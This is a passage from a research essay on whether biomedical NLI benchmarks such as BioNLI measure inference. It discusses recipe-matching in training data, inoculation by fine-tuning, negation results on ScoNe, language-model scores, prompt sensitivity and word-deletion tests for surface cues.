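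Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one small search model on equally sized training sets. For one set, a computer algebra program rewrote formulas and proved the new problems equivalent. For another, they ran the benchmark's own prompt through Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company. For a third, a language model with an unrelated prompt wrote the rewrites, and the algebra program produced the near-misses. They then tested each copy on the benchmark and on problems that different countries had printed in different languages, none of them written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the top result was right.

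| Training set | Benchmark, easiest level | Problems printed in two languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 84.7 |
| Algebra program | 17.1 | 56.5 |
| Language model, unrelated prompt | 46.9 | 78.0 |
| Language model, the benchmark's prompt | 62.4 | 66.3 |

On the benchmark, training on examples generated with the benchmark's own prompt beat training on the algebra program's examples by 45 points. On the human-made pairs, the lead shrank to 10 points, and all three training sets in the table made the model worse than no training at all. Only rewrites from the unrelated prompt, used without any near-misses, improved on the untrained model on those pairs. In the paper's words, "who wins depends on who built the test." Unrelated prompts recovered about half to two thirds of the 45 points, so that share came from language-model writing of any kind, while the rest required the benchmark's own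 prompt. Paraphrasing problems by machine translation into another language and back, with no language model involved, recovered less than 2 points.

They call this recipe-matching. Using another company's model didn't prevent it, and removing copies of test items from the training data wouldn't either, because the trained model learns the style of a procedure. Leaked test items explained only about one of the 45 points.

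Searching for equivalent problems isn't NLI, but a BioNLI classifier can also learn how its test negatives were made. This probably helps most with rule-based negatives, because the rules leave the same trace every time. Part of the gap between 97% and 56% may therefore reflect how consistent each method is rather than how hard its negatives would be for a classifier that wasn't trained on them.

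The same effect makes some reported improvements hard to interpret. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024), GPT-4o turned true travel descriptions into false ones, such as changing "Walking distance to the beach" to "A short drive to the beach". Fine-tuning on such falsehoods improved an NLI model, but GPT-4o had also written the false test items. In the clinical-trial competition, several teams guessed what alterations the organisers would make and made similar ones to their own training data. Systems with extra training data averaged 0.13 higher on faithfulness, though some teams added ordinary NLI datasets instead. Jullien and colleagues worry that systems trained on alterations like the organisers' won't cope with new ones.

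### A direct comparison

The tests differ on nearly every choice that could affect the result:

| Test | False test items | Training items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI | seven rules and one language model | the same rules and model | recall by category |
| Citations | edits, templates, GPT-5.1, published fakes | none | detection and false-alarm rates |
| Answers to questions | swapped answers, or errors by language models | false answers from the same dataset, to set a threshold | false alarms at about 95% recall |
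| Clinical trials | ChatGPT, with human corrections | expert statements, plus each team's additions | changes of answer |
| News summaries | errors by summarisation models | rules, paraphrases or human-labelled errors | accuracy, with both labels weighted equally |

None of these studies trained one classifier on rule-based negatives and another on model-generated ones, then tested both classifiers on both kinds. Inconsistent methods are also a problem in related research. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), most studies of attacks on fact-checking software use versions of one dataset, FEVER, but they have no standard set of models, measures or limits on how far an attack may change a claim.

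BioNLI's builders could run this experiment with the software they already have. From each abstract they would make one negative by rule and one by language model, train a classifier on each kind, test both classifiers on both kinds, and compare the four recalls. If both classifiers did worse on the model-generated negatives, those negatives would be harder in themselves. If each classifier did better on the kind it was trained on, the match between training and test would explain much of the gap. They would also need true conclusions reworded by the language model, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising machine-written text.

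## Does failure on these negatives show a lack of inference?

Failure on these negatives doesn't by itself show a lack of inference. BioLinkBERT accepted 44% of the negatives from constrained decoding (GEN-ND), perhaps because it only matches words. But it could also have accepted many of them because its training data hadn't prepared it for this kind of error, because it lacked the necessary knowledge of biology, or because it was too small for the task. Extra training on the hard cases can help separate these explanations, and it has done so for negation. No published study seems to have tried it on BioNLI's model-generated negatives.

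### From wrong answers to shallow processing

The argument for shallow processing has four steps:

1. The classifier accepts many hypotheses that don't follow from their premises.
2. A system that worked out what the premise implies would reject them.
3. So the classifier doesn't work out what the premise implies.
4. It does well on easier negatives, so it must catch those in some other way, such as by noticing misplaced tags or unfamiliar names.

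Bastan and colleagues make part of this argument when they read their consistency test as evidence that models lack robust reasoning.

A system can reason well and still accept a false hypothesis if it lacks background knowledge. For example, rejecting the claim that a proton gradient helps uracil leave yeast requires knowing that the ionic conditions in the abstract govern that gradient.

The training data could also explain the failures. Scientists wrote about 92% of the training conclusions that no rule had edited, and a language model wrote the rest. A classifier that learned to accept any conclusion without signs of editing would therefore have been right about most of them. The encoders' small size may also have contributed, as may the fact that Bastan and colleagues trained only their top layers.

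Even if the classifier makes no inferences about the hard negatives, it might make some about the easy ones. The fourth step needs its own evidence, such as the high recall on swaps achieved by a classifier that never saw the abstract.

### Extra training on the hard cases

In 2019, Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith proposed inoculation by fine-tuning, a test of whether a classifier fails on a challenge set because the model is weak or because its training data has a gap. The experimenter trains the classifier on a small sample from the challenge set, then tests it again on the rest.

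If a little training on challenge examples raises the model's challenge score to the ordinary level and its ordinary score holds steady, the original training data probably lacked the pattern. If the challenge score stays low, the model probably can't learn the pattern, at least from that many examples. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets differ in some other way, for instance because the challenge set has cues of its own. Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried this on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues and found that some tests became easy while others stayed hard.

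For BioNLI's hard negatives, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After brief training on hard negatives | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lacked the pattern | The gap closes | Test on hard negatives from another generator |
| The classifier lacks the biology | The gap stays, unless the new examples supply the facts | Add the missing fact to the premise |
| The network is too small | The gap stays | Train a larger network on the same data |
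| The classifier only matches words | The gap stays, or closes only for sentences made the same way | Test on hard negatives from another generator |

A classifier that closes the gap may have learned only how the experimenter made the examples. For instance, Naik and colleagues found that a model trained on examples containing "and false is not true" did much worse on examples containing "and green is not red".

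### Negation as a worked case

The clearest example of such an experiment is *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), which uses 1,202 sets of six sentence pairs to test whether a model understands the scope of "not", meaning the part of a sentence that the negation applies to.

In one set, the hypothesis repeats the premise but changes "horse" to "racehorse". If a cowboy fell off a horse, he didn't necessarily fall off a racehorse, so the hypothesis doesn't follow. If he did not fall off a horse, he did not fall off a racehorse, so the hypothesis follows. A negation elsewhere in the sentence makes no difference, and two negations that both apply to the fall cancel out.

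She et al. used a DeBERTa classifier that other researchers had trained on three large NLI datasets. They trained it further on MoNLI, which has sentences with one relevant negation, and then on MoNLI and part of ScoNe together. The table gives its accuracy on the test sets.

| Negations in the sentence | Example premise | Before (%) | After MoNLI (%) | After MoNLI and ScoNe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
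| None | He fell off a horse | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100 |
| One, irrelevant | He did not fear anything until he fell off a horse | 86.0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Two, irrelevant | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Two, cancelling out | There is no way that he did not fall off a horse | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100 |
| One, relevant | He did not fall off a horse | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |
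| One relevant, one irrelevant | He did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |

A score of 5% is far below chance, so DeBERTa was making a systematic mistake. It answered roughly as if the negations weren't there. That also explains its 91% on cancelling negations, since ignoring both of them gives the right answer.

After training on MoNLI, the model behaved as if it had learned to reverse its answer whenever any negation applied to the noun. This rule gives the right answer in every row except the one with cancelling negations, where accuracy fell to 8.9%. MoNLI contains no such sentences, so the model could not have learned from it that two negations cancel. After She and colleagues added examples to the training data, the same model scored 100% in every row.

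The network was therefore large enough, and its failure came from its training data. It hadn't memorised the answers for particular nouns, because She and colleagues used different noun pairs for training and testing. But the training and test sentences had the same six structures, and most of the negations used "not", so the result doesn't show how the network would handle "hardly" or "without".

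Larger models also failed on ScoNe in 2023, though their results depended on the format of the task. OpenAI's InstructGPT got 82% right overall when given a few worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step. It got 89% to 99% right on the kinds of pairs where a reader could ignore the negations, but only 69% and 43% on the two kinds where the reader could not.

She and colleagues then gave the same model 74 sets of unfinished stories. In one set, Glen is a fan of learning math in the first version, isn't in the second, and "isn't just a fan" but obsessive in the third. Each version breaks off when Glen finds out that his new school requires calculus, and the model has to finish the sentence in a way that fits. Its endings were coherent 92% of the time without examples and 95% with them. She and colleagues judged the endings themselves, and the stories are easier to get right by association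 than the NLI pairs. Still, the model could handle negation in a story but often failed to in NLI pairs.

BioNLI's closest equivalent to this experiment is training on the balanced set, which did not close the gap. But that set contained only 39 more GEN-ND negatives than the full set, so it barely tested whether more examples would help.

### Do large models still fail on BioNLI?

Much larger models have trouble with BioNLI too, unless they train on it or see labelled examples from it. Yang and colleagues tested 56 language models on BioNLI and on MedNLI, the clinical dataset, in 12 languages without training them on either. The BioNLI figures below come from one of five runs, and the MedNLI figures are averages over all five. (Wolof is a West African language with little text online.)

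| Model | BioNLI, English (%) | BioNLI, Wolof (%) | MedNLI, English (%) | MedNLI, Wolof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 75.2 | 44.9 | 85.7 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 86.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.2 | 71.2 | 85.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 16.3 | 81.8 | 27.3 |

Claude 4.0 Sonnet had the highest English score on BioNLI in that run. Newer models in *HealMed* did only slightly better, with a best score of 79.3%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.2% and DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 63.6%. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with reasoning set to the minimum.

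The Wolof results suggest that BioNLI scores depend heavily on which label a model tends to choose. Qwen2.5-72B scored at chance on the Wolof version of MedNLI, which has three labels, so it apparently can't read Wolof well. Yet it scored higher on BioNLI in Wolof than in English, probably because it usually answered "does not follow", the correct label for 78% of the pairs in the 2022 test set. GPT-4o's 16.3% would make sense if it usually gave the opposite answer.

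GPT-4o's English score is also informative. Suppose that Yang and colleagues' version has the same mix of pairs as the 2022 test set, and that GPT-4o accepted 80% of the true hypotheses. Then it caught only about 36% of the negatives:

(45.5 − 0.80 × 22) / 78 ≈ 0.36

Entity swaps made up more than half of the negatives in 2022, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least a third of the swaps, while BioLinkBERT caught 97% of them. The example pair that Yang and colleagues print has no entity markers, so GPT-4o may not have had markers to help it. If this rough estimate is right, entity swaps are easy mainly for classifiers that have learned what BioNLI's swaps look like.

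Li and colleagues found that scores also vary greatly with the experimental setup. In the 2024 version of their benchmark, they measured the macro-F1 of three open models with and without labelled examples that a search system retrieved from the training set.

| Model | No examples | Keyword search | Contriever | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 62.6 | 45.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |
| MedLLaMA-13B | 61.1 | 48.8 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
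| LLaMA3-8B | 6.7 | 19.2 | 63.9 | 56.9 |

Contriever and MedCPT are neural search models, and MedCPT was trained on biomedical data. LLaMA2-13B's score differed by 34 points depending on which of the two its examples came from.

LLaMA3-8B's macro-F1 of 6.7 can't be an ordinary measure of ability. A program that gives the same answer every time has a macro-F1 of *p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of pairs with that label. With 78% negatives, always answering "does not follow" would score 44, and always answering "follows" would score 18. LLaMA3-8B probably often gave outputs other than the two labels.

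The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models* (Liang and Sonntag, 2025) compared three prompts on 500 statements about clinical trials. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 with a prompt that asked only for a label, 0.77 with an added instruction to evaluate step by step, and 0.86 with a longer prompt that told it to explain the key terms, find the relevant facts in the report, and check each part of the claim against them before answering. The model was the same each time, so its lower scores are weak evidence about the limits of its ability.

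They also gave GPT-4o-mini's written evaluations to smaller models, which then only had to choose the label. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. Much of that model's difficulty was evidently in comparing the claim with the evidence.

Li and colleagues don't appear to break down their BioNLI scores by category either. It's therefore unknown whether today's models do worse on the model-generated negatives than on the swaps, or whether the pattern from 2022 has reversed. The models' answers already exist, so the researchers could find out by matching each test pair to its category.

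### When a cue and an inference give the same answer

Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model may reach the right label from a cue, by inference or from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis investigated this by deleting words that a human reader would need. With its nouns removed, "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The paid the". They then measured how much of each system's performance survived, with the formula

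*R* = 100 · (*s* without nouns − *c*) / (*s* intact − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. For example, the encoder RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI, the general dataset used to train the HANS models, and 72.8% after the nouns were removed. Guessing gives 33.3%, so *R* is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%. The tests covered eight language models, as well as encoders trained on NLI data. The table shows some of the results.

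| System | MNLI accuracy (%) | *R* without nouns, MNLI | ANLI accuracy (%) | *R* without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a live model. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the only system that did not follow this pattern, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

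Deleting words also pushed some models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs, and its raw accuracy implied an *R* of 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting a model's average score for each label before picking the label with the highest score. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* to 49%. The false-alarm adjustment for BioNLI has the same purpose.

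The evidence suggests that the models did not simply remember MNLI, although it is old and widely copied. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training data, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related collection for passages from the benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. The open models' performance also fell about as much on items whose premises were in that collection as on the others.

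Surface cues fit the results better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses alone and picked out the items it got right. When they deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", it lost more on these items than on the rest. Two other open models showed the same pattern, but closed models mostly did not.

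The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs that none of the models could have seen. The premises are sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after September 1, 2026. For 316 of the pairs, two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Each of the other 52 matches the first version of a sentence in a new article with its current version. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

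| | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Language models' accuracy, intact text | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| *R* without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| *R* with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more of it on the pairs without cues. So the models could use the cues when they were present, but they also did very well without them. This evidence is somewhat limited because most pairs had only one annotator and the pairs were easier than MNLI's. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

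The experiment also can't show what a model does with an intact pair. The model may use "not" as a cue only when the nouns are gone, and compare the two sentences properly when it has them. As Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out, if a cue and an inference lead to the same benchmark score, the score doesn't show which one a model used. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 finding that NLI models trained on data with hypothesis-only cues don't necessarily rely on them.

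On biomedical text, models may also get right answers from prior knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering dataset. Without the evidence passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premises. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using prior knowledge of biology. A language model could answer some BioNLI pairs this way, especially if the source paper was in its training data.

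### What this means for BioNLI's categories

BioLinkBERT's 97% recall on swapped names is not evidence of inference, because a version that was not given the abstract still reached 91%. The full model may have worked out from the abstract which molecule acts on which, but testing this requires pairs where the cue and the correct label disagree.

An expert could write such pairs. For swapped positions, the expert could rephrase true conclusions to put the regulated molecule first, as in "The increase in pH is induced by ABA". A classifier that relies on the order of the tags would reject this sentence, while one that understood the abstract would accept it. For swapped names, the expert could clean up leftovers like the stray "(i)" and check whether recall falls.

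Low recall on the model-generated negatives is just as ambiguous. DeBERTa's score on relevant negations rose from 5% to 100% after further training. Wrong labels probably also account for a few points of the gap on GEN-ND.

BioLinkBERT judged GEN-ND sentences about as well without the abstract as with it, which is a better sign of missing inference than failure on these negatives. This result covers only one trained classifier, and the same encoder might use the abstract after different training.

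Researchers can also examine the network directly. She et al. describe two programs that both solve ScoNe. One checks each negation separately and reverses the answer if exactly one is relevant. The other counts the relevant negations and reverses the answer if the count is one. The programs always give the same answers, so test scores cannot show which one a network resembles. A researcher could copy part of the network's internal state from one sentence into its processing of another, and check whether the answer changes as it would under one of the programs.

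These methods are still unreliable. Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation of how a network works should be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict the network's behavior on new inputs. They rate four common families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Their example is an imaginary translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A component that is active for every doctor might represent the profession or the gender, and nobody can tell which without testing the model on a female doctor. Similarly, a component that responds to BioNLI's swapped sentences might be detecting the false conclusion or just the tags or leftovers, and nobody could tell which without testing the classifier on a true conclusion that has the same tags or leftovers.
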